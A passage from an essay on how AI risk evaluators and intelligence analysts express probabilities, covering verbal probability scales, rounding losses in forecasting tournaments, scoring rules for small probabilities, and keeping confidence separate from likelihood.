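Official definitions do not fully replace these private meanings. Dhami also describes a study in which 61 Canadian and British analysts judged how well different percentages fitted the terms on the American and British scales. They put the terms in roughly the official order but gave them different numbers. Readers seem much better able to judge from words which of two risks is larger than how large either risk is.

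The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes definitions of its probability words, so its reports are a good test of whether readers understand such words as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities were meant in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. The answers were often far from the official meanings, even among volunteers who had the definitions in front of them, and they varied with people's views on climate change. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. Readers generally placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones.

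Readers also interpret probability words differently depending on the event described. Dhami cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which analysts and students gave the same words higher probabilities when the words described a military operation failing than when they described it succeeding. If this carries over to AI, readers will take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about a catastrophe than in one about a successful product launch. Kent, however, wrote that calling something important "improbable" when it has a 30% chance of being true will probably sound more dismissive than the writer intends. Because these effects run in opposite directions, an evaluator cannot correct for misreading by always picking a slightly stronger or weaker word.

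Printing the number beside the word helps a good deal, provided that readers do not have to look for it. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the Directive 203 terms to 924 people online:

- The first group saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".
- The second group could click to open the full table.
- The third group could see the range by moving the mouse over the term.
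- The fourth group saw only the words.

Interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time with the brackets and 32% with words alone. The clickable table and the mouse-over did not help much, and a glossary at the back of a 200-page risk report would probably do no better.

Even with the range in front of them, people interpreted the word as a probability outside it about a third of the time, perhaps because they were still influenced by the word's everyday meaning. *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers produced better agreement with the intended meaning than words did, and adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit. An evaluator can keep the word to make a sentence easier to read, while relying on the number to convey the probability.

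### "Low" and "very low" in AI risk reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Source of risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging organisations that rely on them | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research in fields such as AI itself | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

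The summary containing these ratings gives no probabilities for them, and even their order is unclear. "Very low but not negligible" sounds higher than "very low". That reading would suggest that the risk from automated research is negligible, which Anthropic does not say. Directly below the table, the company describes all four risks as "low", so a reader who skips to that sentence misses the distinctions.

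Anthropic quantifies one phrase in its discussion of sabotage, giving a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". Readers need the starting probability to interpret this, because a 50% rise could be from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 10% to 15%.

An error in June 2026 showed how little information readers have for interpreting probability words. On 9 June, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card's opening summary covered alignment risk, which is the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, and said Anthropic's assessment "remains that risk is low". The detailed section rated the same risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Two days later, Anthropic corrected other details of the card, including the spelling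 of "behaviour", but left "low" in place. On 25 June, it changed "low" to "very low" and noted the correction in the changelog.

An executive who had read only the summary would have had the wrong rating for 16 days. The mistake may have harmed nobody, and Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it openly. But a discrepancy between "low" and "very low" is much easier to miss than one between, say, 1% and 0.1%. The difference also matters to Anthropic, which deliberately changed this same rating from "very low" to "low" in August, as it explained in a later card. Readers saw the same one-word difference twice in a few months, first as an editing error and then as a change in Anthropic's assessment.

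The weapons ratings in the June card raise a similar problem. Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", where the February rating had been "very low but not negligible". The word "still" suggests that nothing had changed, even though Anthropic had dropped "very". It called the risk from novel weapons low in both February and June, but in June it added "but higher than for any previous model". This comparison is useful because it shows that the risk has risen within the band, but it does not show by how much, or how near the risk now is to the top of "low".

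Outside evaluators use undefined words too. METR wrote in its assessment for the same card that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Under Directive 203, "likely" means 55% to 80%, which would leave a 20% to 45% chance that the model could do it. METR did not say it was using that scale and may have meant something much closer to certainty. It also said that its tests could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities and that a more confident assessment would need more time and information. In the opening summary, Anthropic wrote only that METR's testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion. This is accurate, but a decision maker who read only the summary would not learn that METR had hedged.

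Other developers mostly rate capabilities, which avoids the word "low" but does not supply a likelihood. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not specify how probable that harm has to be. Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", with an earlier alert threshold as a warning. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) does set a numerical limit for release, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests put to it in testing. This is a clear and checkable standard for a safeguard, but a reader should not treat the 5% as the probability that someone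 will be hurt.

### The case for words

Words are quick, and people can use them in conversation. A former intelligence analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that the best analysis often reaches officials in an email or a phone call, where nobody consults a seven-band table. The analyst had worked on thousands of assessments and found that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. The analyst therefore proposes a scale with only four bands, which people might actually use. That could suit a forecast about an election or a peace deal. It would be useless for the AI example, because all five evaluators' estimates are below 30% and would be labeled "unlikely".

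A numerical range conveys a vague judgment better than a word does, even though vagueness is a more serious argument for using words. Dhami describes Canadian analysts who were reluctant to give numbers because they found them hard to work out for one-off events and feared that readers would see precision that wasn't there. Evaluators of AI models have the same difficulty. They can give a range as wide as their uncertainty, and the reader can see how wide it is. If they write "low" instead, the reader can't tell whether they mean 0.5% to 1% or 0.01% to 10%. Coarse bands also discard some of the accuracy that forecasters have.

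The Canadian analysts' third worry was that others would use the numbers to score their performance. It is understandable that analysts would prefer words for this reason, but being able to score their judgments is a good reason for a decision maker to ask for numbers. If an evaluator calls ten events "unlikely" and three of them happen, nobody can judge the evaluator's calibration without first settling what "unlikely" meant.

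Analysts' preference for words may also be weaker than it looks. For *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2023) asked intelligence analysts and members of the public whether they preferred probabilities in words or numbers. The analysts were about evenly split, while most of the public preferred numbers. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative. A developer could ask its board which format it prefers instead of assuming it would rather read phrases like "very low".

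Probability words work best for ranking risks, or within a small group that has used them together for years and checked what everyone means by them. An evaluator can reasonably write that one model is riskier than its predecessor, or that theft of the model worries the team more than misuse by customers. Words are also adequate when every plausible reading leads to the same decision. If no reasonable person could take "almost certain" to mean less than 50%, and the decision maker would act at anything above 10%, a percentage adds little.

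Kent's unmodified "possible" is the hardest case, because evaluators sometimes cannot say how probable a harm is. They should then say so, but they can usually rule out some probabilities. An evaluator who can say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 5% can report that range, and the decision maker will see that it includes the 2% threshold.

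## How much information rounding loses

Evaluators who report numbers have to decide how precisely to state them. Many intelligence professionals regard fine distinctions as false precision. Mark Lowenthal, in a standard textbook for the field, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from how strongly the analyst feels. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this view in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding forecasts. If the fine detail in a forecast is noise, rounding should not make it less accurate.

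### A test on 888,328 forecasts

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Friedman and colleagues used forecasts from everyone who had made at least 25 in a year, which gave them 888,328 probabilities from 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2015.

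They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands and moved every forecast to the midpoint of its band. They did this in four ways, each based on a habit of intelligence writing:

- Two bands, with midpoints of 25% and 75%, represent phrases such as "we assess", from which a reader learns only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not.
- Three bands, with midpoints of 17%, 50% and 83%, represent low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities.
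- Seven equal bands, each about 14 points wide, represent a list of probability words from the US National Intelligence Council.
- Seven unequal bands follow the Directive 203 table, whose outermost bands are the narrowest.

The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

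Rounding can improve or worsen this score. Suppose a forecaster says 5%, which the three-band system rounds to 17%. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.028. If it does happen, the score improves from 0.90 to 0.69. Rounding therefore worsens the scores of forecasters who were right to be confident and improves the scores of those who were overconfident, and only data can show which effect is larger.

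Friedman and colleagues expressed the loss as the percentage increase in a group's average score on a question after rounding. For example, a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 is a loss of 25%. They counted each question once, however many people had answered it, because forecasts on the same question are not independent. The table gives the median loss across questions, with the mean in brackets.

| Forecasters | Directive 203 | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
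|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% (0.7%) | 1.2% (1.9%) | 7.3% (11.8%) | 22.1% (31.4%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% (0.5%) | 0.2% (0.5%) | 3.6% (5.9%) | 9.9% (15.0%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% (0.8%) | 2.4% (3.3%) | 11.0% (17.8%) | 30.1% (48.6%) |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% (6.1%) | 10.2% (40.4%) | 54.7% (236.1%) | 141.7% (562.0%) |

Rounding probabilities to two or three bands loses a lot of accuracy, even for untrained people, but rounding to the seven Directive 203 bands loses very little for most forecasters. That loss is statistically clear, but at less than 1% of a typical score it is too small to matter much. An agency that replaced "we assess" with the directive's seven terms would preserve nearly all the accuracy of its ordinary forecasters' judgments.

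Superforecasters lose more from rounding because their forecasts contain more information. Their mean losses are very large partly because rounding can multiply a tiny score many times over. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. A few questions like this can dominate a mean, so the medians are the better guide.

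All these figures also assume that the reader converts each word back to the exact midpoint of its band. Real readers don't, so the study measures only the loss from rounding, not the loss from misreading.

### Where on the scale the detail matters

Friedman and colleagues also split the results by the original estimate, using the seven equal bands. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every band, but the loss was far larger in the lowest and highest bands. Their median loss of accuracy was 1% for estimates near even odds and 32% for estimates of 14% or less.

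For forecasters as a whole, rounding those low estimates to about 7% slightly improved the median score, by 0.5%. With a logarithmic score, which punishes misplaced certainty more severely, the improvement was 7.5%. Many people had given estimates close to zero without good reason, and rounding made those estimates less extreme. Rounding therefore lost the most information when applied to small probabilities from the best forecasters, but it often improved those from typical forecasters. An evaluator who reports 0.1% is implicitly claiming to judge small probabilities as well as a superforecaster.

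Rounding also lost information in harder and longer-range forecasts. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues set aside 109,240 easy forecasts, which were made in the last two weeks before a question closed and gave a probability within five points of 0% or 100%. They divided the rest into three equal groups by time remaining and found broadly similar losses in each.

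The minimum number of equal bands needed to avoid a detectable loss from rounding varied by question. It averaged 6.1 across 375 questions and exceeded seven for 42% of them. Grouping the questions into 11 regions and 15 topics did little to predict this minimum, so no region or topic stood out as one where precision is pointless.

The same method estimates how many bands each person's forecasts can support. The number was 11.3 for the average superforecaster and about three for an untrained person of average skill who worked alone. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning added roughly two-thirds of a band. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that only mathematically minded analysts should give numbers. These counts are low estimates, because rounding can cause a real loss that is too small to detect in one person's record.

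### Why the Brier score hides errors in small probabilities

Let *p* be the true probability of a harm and *r* the probability that an evaluator reports. The harm happens with probability *p*, and the score is then (1 − *r*)². Otherwise the score is *r*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Someone who knew and reported the true probability *p* would still expect to score *p*(1 − *p*), because the outcome is uncertain. Reporting *r* instead adds (*r* − *p*)² to the expected penalty. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, uses this version.

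If evaluator A is right that the harm has a 0.1% probability, and the report gives 3%, the midpoint of Directive 203's lowest band, the extra penalty is 0.029², or about 0.0008. The average score in the tournament was 0.153, so an error of this size on every question would have worsened the average by about half of 1%. Reporting 52.9% when the true probability is 50% adds the same penalty.

The two errors have very different consequences for a decision maker. If the harm would cost $10 billion, its expected cost is $10 million at 0.1% and $300 million at 3%. Reporting 3% therefore overstates the expected cost thirtyfold, which could lead the decision maker to cancel a release or buy safeguards that are not worth their price. In the 52.9% case, the report overstates the expected cost by 6%.

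The Brier score also rewards forecasters for rounding small risks down to zero. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event whose true probability is 0.1%. A forecaster who says 0% can expect a better Brier score than anyone who says more than 0.2%. An evaluator who called such a harm impossible could therefore expect a better score than a colleague who put it at 0.3%, even though only the colleague warned of the risk. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the same criticism about weather-style forecasts and adds that the distortion grows as events become rarer.

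A logarithmic score deals with this better. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the harm occurs, someone who had said 3% pays 3.5 and someone who had said 0.1% pays 6.9. Someone who had said 0% pays an infinite penalty. The expected extra penalties for four errors are as follows:

| True probability | Reported | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
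|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.9% | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.0008 | 0.026 |
| 3% | 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.073 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty is the same for the first three errors. The logarithmic penalty is about 15 times as high for overstating the 0.1% risk as for the error near 50%, and understating a 3% risk nearly triples that higher penalty. Understating the risk of a catastrophe is usually worse than overstating it, so the logarithmic score ranks these errors in the right order.

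Infinite penalties are awkward in practice. In the tournament, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and Friedman and colleagues had to change them to 1% and 99% before calculating logarithmic scores. Setting a minimum probability creates another problem. *AlphaBet* shows that if the scorer treats everything below 0.1% as 0.1%, a forecaster who believes the chance is below that does best by reporting zero. A developer that scores its evaluators with logarithmic scores should forbid answers of 0% and set any minimum far below the smallest estimate it expects.

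Odds show the same errors without any scoring. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 3% is about 1 to 32. By contrast, 50% is 1 to 1 and 52.9% is about 1.1 to 1, although the difference in percentage points is the same. In odds, A's estimate is clearly far from the midpoint of the official band.

### The five estimates on an official scale

Directive 203 has no term for the estimates of evaluators A (0.1%) and B (0.5%). The estimates of C (1%) and D (5%) are at the two ends of its lowest band. D's estimate and E's (20%) are each on the boundary between two terms.

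Suppose all five have to use the scale anyway, and a reader takes each term at its midpoint. The table compares the result with rounding to two other scales, one that goes up by factors of ten (0.1%, 1%, 10%) and one that goes up by factors of about three (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%). On these two scales, each estimate is rounded to the step closest to it in ratio.

| Evaluator | Estimate | Directive 203 | Factors of ten | Factors of three |
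|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| C | 1% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| D | 5% | 3% or 12.5% | 10% | 3% |
| E | 20% | 12.5% or 32.5% | 10% | 30% |

Rounding to the official scale moves A, B and C above the 2% decision threshold, so they appear to oppose a release they would have supported. The median rises from 1% to 3%.

Both ratio scales keep A, B and C below the threshold and D and E above it. Rounding to steps of ten can change an estimate by up to a little over a factor of three, and rounding to steps of three by up to a little under a factor of two. The finer steps also keep B separate from C, which matters if the decision maker wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved the risk or left it unchanged.

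Ratio steps work badly for higher probabilities. Moving E from 20% to 30% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score if E was right, about 12 times the penalty for moving A from 0.1% to 3%. It is better to use ratios below about 10% and percentage points above that. Rounding can also push an estimate over the threshold. For example, 1.8% is closer to 3% than to 1% as a ratio, so it would round to 3% and appear to be over the 2% threshold. The simplest remedy is to leave estimates near the threshold unrounded, or to make the threshold the edge of a band.

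### What the tournament shows about one in a thousand

The tournament offers no direct evidence about estimates near 0.1%. Friedman and colleagues considered no scale finer than whole percentages, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. When they divided the scale into equal bands, the lowest covered everything up to 14%. Even with the average superforecaster's 11.3 bands, each band would be about nine percentage points wide, so A, B, C and D would all fall in the same one.

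More forecasts from the same tournament would not have helped much, because the limit is the number of events. If all 380 questions had concerned harms with a true probability of 0.1%, there would have been a 68% chance that none of them happened. If the true probability had been 0.3%, that chance would still have been 32%. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 comparable cases without an occurrence, and nobody will release that many frontier models under comparable conditions.

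Larger and more recent records have the same problem. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) analysed 1,141 resolved questions from his company's prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. When he grouped prices into five-point bands, they differed from the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average. That is excellent accuracy for an election forecast, but an error of one point could mean reporting a true probability of 1.1% as 0.1%, which is eleven times too low.

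The time horizons also differ. The five evaluators are forecasting a whole year of use, during which attackers learn and safeguards change, while the average tournament forecast was for about 11 weeks ahead. Rounding lost information across the horizons that the tournament covered, which is mildly encouraging. Superforecasters lost most from rounding at the low end of the scale, so there is no sign that they were unable to distinguish between small probabilities, but we can only guess whether they could do so at 0.1%.

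### How accurate analysts have been

If rounding small probabilities makes typical forecasters more accurate and the best forecasters less accurate, a decision maker needs to know which group an evaluator resembles. There is no long public record of AI evaluators' probabilities. Records exist for intelligence analysts, but they conflict on which group the analysts resemble.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) gives the most favourable picture of analysts' accuracy. It covers 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made by 15 Canadian government analysts between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. They were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this caution comes from having to defend every judgment to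 managers and sceptical readers. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration and underconfidence. Easy topics did not seem to explain these results.

These analysts used a nine-point scale with no option between 0% and 10%, so their record does not show whether they could tell 1% from 5%. Good average calibration can also hide what happens to low-probability forecasts. Mandel and Barnes reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6 by making every forecast more extreme, which meant changing each 10% to 0%. An AI developer that applied the same correction would delete every warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe from its reports, and its calibration statistics might improve. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations against copying the correction without first studying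 their own forecasts.

Quick surveys give the least favourable picture. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at defence colleges. Statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than answering 50% to everything. Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

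The two groups also worked differently. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions and had their forecasts reviewed, while the officials gave quick answers on many subjects. A staff poll about a new model is more like the officials' survey than the Canadian reports. If an evaluator takes a minute to write "0.1%" on a form, the decision maker should suspect that the real probability is higher. A figure that colleagues have reviewed critically deserves more trust.

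American analysts' reports did worse than the Canadian ones. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies, using 99 questions drawn from the reports. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probabilities they seemed to imply. On average, the reports were 42 percentage points away from the truth, compared with 30 for the market.

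Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed what this comparison measured. The five readers had given their own forecasts just before interpreting the reports, and the two sets of numbers were strongly correlated, so he argued that the readers had probably substituted their own opinions for the reports' contents. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be correlated. His more convincing finding is that the readers' own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the probabilities they drew from the reports (lower is better). Since five individuals who wrote down numbers did about as well as the market, the study does not show that markets beat analysts.

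Both sides' results suggest that the prose loses information, and that this matters more than the choice between 60% and 65%. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 points. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that forecasts in about ten years of Canadian data were accurate, but that much of the accuracy disappeared if readers relied on their own understanding of the words.

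### How many digits to report

Between 10% and 90%, the evidence supports rounding to the nearest ten points for most evaluators and to the nearest five for those with a good record. This is slightly finer than the bands that Friedman and colleagues could confirm, but their counts are low estimates, and a little excess detail does almost no harm. Writing 37% where 40% would do, for example, probably misleads nobody. Calculations should still use the unrounded figures, since rounding before averaging adds errors for no benefit.

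An unaided probability judgment below 10% can support at most one significant digit, so an evaluator can report 0.1% but not 0.13%. No forecasting record yet shows that people can distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%, so evaluators have to justify even that one digit by how they reached it. Suppose evaluator A estimates a 10% chance that a capable group tries to misuse the model within the year, a 5% chance that the group then gets past the safeguards, and a 20% chance that the model's help then makes the difference. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. Evaluators can check their calibration on each kind of judgment far more easily than on the product.

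Errors in the three judgments also multiply. If each judgment is half what it should be, the true figure is 0.8%, still below the 2% threshold. If each is a third of what it should be, the true figure is 2.7%, and the model should not be released. For an estimate built like this, steps of ten reflect the uncertainty better than steps of three, and the report should print the three factors beside the product.

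Evaluators need a large count of observed events to justify a second significant digit. If testers recorded 13 safeguard failures in 10,000 independent attempts, the observed rate would be 0.13%. Because of chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.22%, so the evaluator should still write 0.1%.

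## Keeping confidence apart from likelihood

Two evaluators can both estimate a likelihood of 5%, one after months of testing and the other after an afternoon's thought, and careful rounding won't show the reader this difference. Evaluators have to report confidence (how well founded the estimate is) separately from likelihood, because readers can't infer either from the other.

"Probably, but with low confidence" makes sense, though it sounds odd because in everyday speech "I'm confident it will happen" means "it's very likely to happen". A detective who has heard one witness may think a suspect is probably guilty but also know that a single phone record could clear him. Confidence can also be high when likelihood is low, as when someone is sure that a card from a shuffled pack has only a one-in-four chance of being a diamond. METR relied on this distinction when it accepted Anthropic's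 conclusion about automated research but not the argument for it.

### How the two get merged

Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. It doesn't allow a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst should write that a raid will probably succeed, and say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on one source. Leaving out either the likelihood or the confidence level also avoids mixing them, but the reader then has to guess what the remaining one means.

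The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, a joint judgment by American intelligence agencies, mixed confidence with likelihood. Its introductory pages defined confidence by the quality of the information behind a judgment. But Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, found that the summary then used the word 19 times to convey how likely a statement was to be true. It never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment. For example, it expressed "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007. A reader could not tell whether this meant a 20% or a 60% chance that Iran had restarted it.

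Friedman and Zeckhauser noticed that the drafters tended to use "confidence" for things that had already happened and probability words for the future. AI evaluators could fall into the same habit, because they also judge something that is already true or false, namely whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 weapons threshold, a judgment the company held "with some uncertainty". This could mean that the company saw a one-in-five chance of being wrong, that it had little evidence, or both.

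The Iran estimate was not unusual in giving so few probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser went through 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994:

- 200 (53%) examined a single possibility without explaining the alternatives.
- 70 (18%) discussed several outcomes without giving even a verbal sense of how probable each was.
- 16 (4%) used any numerical expression of probability, including phrases like "close to even".

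Only one estimate, about the 1990 crisis in the Soviet Union, listed more than two outcomes in a table with a rough probability for each. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that stating confidence separately addresses analysts' fear that numbers look too precise. In the Iran estimate, analysts judged it "unlikely" that Iran would enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. That wording could mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, based on either speculation or reliable information. Anyone deciding what to do about Iran would want to know which of the four combinations the analysts meant.

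The 2002 estimate on Iraq did more damage. It said with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

### Three parts of confidence

In a later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" is itself a mixture. American guidelines have defined it by the number and quality of sources, gaps in knowledge, the potential for deception and the strength of the reasoning, all on one scale from low to high. Some of these are poor guides, since one conclusive source can be worth more than ten weak ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have analysts report three things instead:

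- *Reliability of the evidence* is how far a judgment comes from facts about the case rather than from prior assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because few people do, or because a dozen tests were negative. Only the second answer depends on evidence about her.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ. Climate scientists work from detailed simulations, which leave little room for guesswork, but different models still give substantially different results.
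- *Responsiveness* is how far an estimate could move if obtainable new evidence arrived. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute, but another month of study would hardly change it.

The spread of a panel's estimates can be narrower than the range of reasonable opinion. Five evaluators from one company may agree closely on a question that outsiders would answer very differently.

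Two presidential decisions show why a report should state responsiveness separately. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgment because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. In 2011 President Obama approved the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected compound, although the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and Morell put it at 60%.

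According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the analysts were more certain about Syria than about bin Laden, had better evidence and agreed more. But the reactor was years away from producing weapons material, so the United States could keep watching it. In the bin Laden case, the agencies had spent months looking for better evidence and had run out of ways to get it, while every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave. These accounts come largely from the memoirs of the officials involved, and both presidents had other reasons for what they did. Still, labeling both cases "low confidence" would have hidden the fact that the United States could get more information about the reactor but not about bin Laden.

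### Two evaluators who both say 5%

Suppose two evaluators each estimate a 5% chance that an attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. One has evidence equivalent to seeing one success in 20 attempts, and the other has evidence equivalent to seeing ten successes in 200.

A *Beta distribution* is a standard way to describe such beliefs about an unknown rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) works as if the evaluator had already counted *a* safeguard failures and *b* attempts that the safeguards stopped. The estimated probability that the next attempt succeeds is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new failure adds one to *a*. The evaluator with little evidence starts at Beta(1, 19), and one more failure raises the estimate to 2/21, or about 9.5%. The other evaluator starts at Beta(10, 190), and the same failure raises the estimate to 11/201, or about 5.5%.

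| | Thin evidence | Thick evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 5% | 5% |
| Range with a 90% chance of containing the true rate | 0.3% to 15% | 3% to 8% |
| Estimate after one more failure | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Estimate after one more blocked attempt | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Blocked attempts in a row needed to halve the estimate | 20 | 200 |

In this example the parts of confidence change together, because more testing makes the evidence more reliable, narrows the range and makes the estimate harder to move. This would no longer hold if the developer's launch date left no time for further testing. The thin-evidence estimate would be just as poorly founded as before, but its responsiveness would fall to zero because no new results could change it, and the decision maker would have to treat the 5% as final.

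### When one probability is enough

A Bayesian, someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, may object that none of this matters to the choice. If each successful attempt does $100 million of damage, the expected damage from the next attempt is $5 million for both evaluators. The evaluator with thin evidence has already allowed for the safeguards being much worse or much better than they look. Preferring a well-founded 5% to a poorly founded 5% is *ambiguity aversion*, which most decision theorists consider a mistake, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge.

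The objection is right about a single choice that someone has to make now. Low confidence is not a reason to add a margin to the estimate, because an evaluator who expected the next test to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. The thin-evidence evaluator sees a 5% chance that the test will raise the estimate to 9.5% and a 95% chance that it will lower it to 4.8%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 5%, which is the current estimate.

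But evaluators must report the probability of the event the decision maker cares about. Suppose attackers will make 20 attempts and the developer wants to know the chance that at least one succeeds. The thick-evidence evaluator should say 62% and the thin-evidence evaluator 51%, although they give the same probability for any single attempt. The second figure is lower because the thin-evidence evaluator gives more weight to two extreme cases: very strong safeguards, which would probably stop all 20 attempts, and very weak ones, which would fail several times. So evaluators who give the same estimate for one attempt may still disagree about a year of use.

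Confidence also matters when the decision maker can wait, because further testing is worthwhile only if it might change the estimate. It matters, too, when the decision has to be justified to others. American courts don't convict people on a high probability of guilt alone, and they exclude some kinds of evidence they consider unreliable, such as hearsay. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that people expect something similar of governments that use force. A regulator who blocks a product may have to meet the same expectation.

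### Two experiments

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions. They recruited 223 national security professionals at the National War College, which teaches mid-career American officers and civilian officials and some foreign officers. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, the researchers randomly varied whether analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at 60% or 75%, whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether they said more investigation could or would not substantially change their assessment.

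Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting was ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public. The probability and each part of confidence had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. All of them significantly affected approval except reliability of evidence, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). Responsiveness affected willingness to wait for more information at least twice as much as it affected any other rating, as it should under the Bayesian argument.

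The average willingness to wait also depended on disagreement:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

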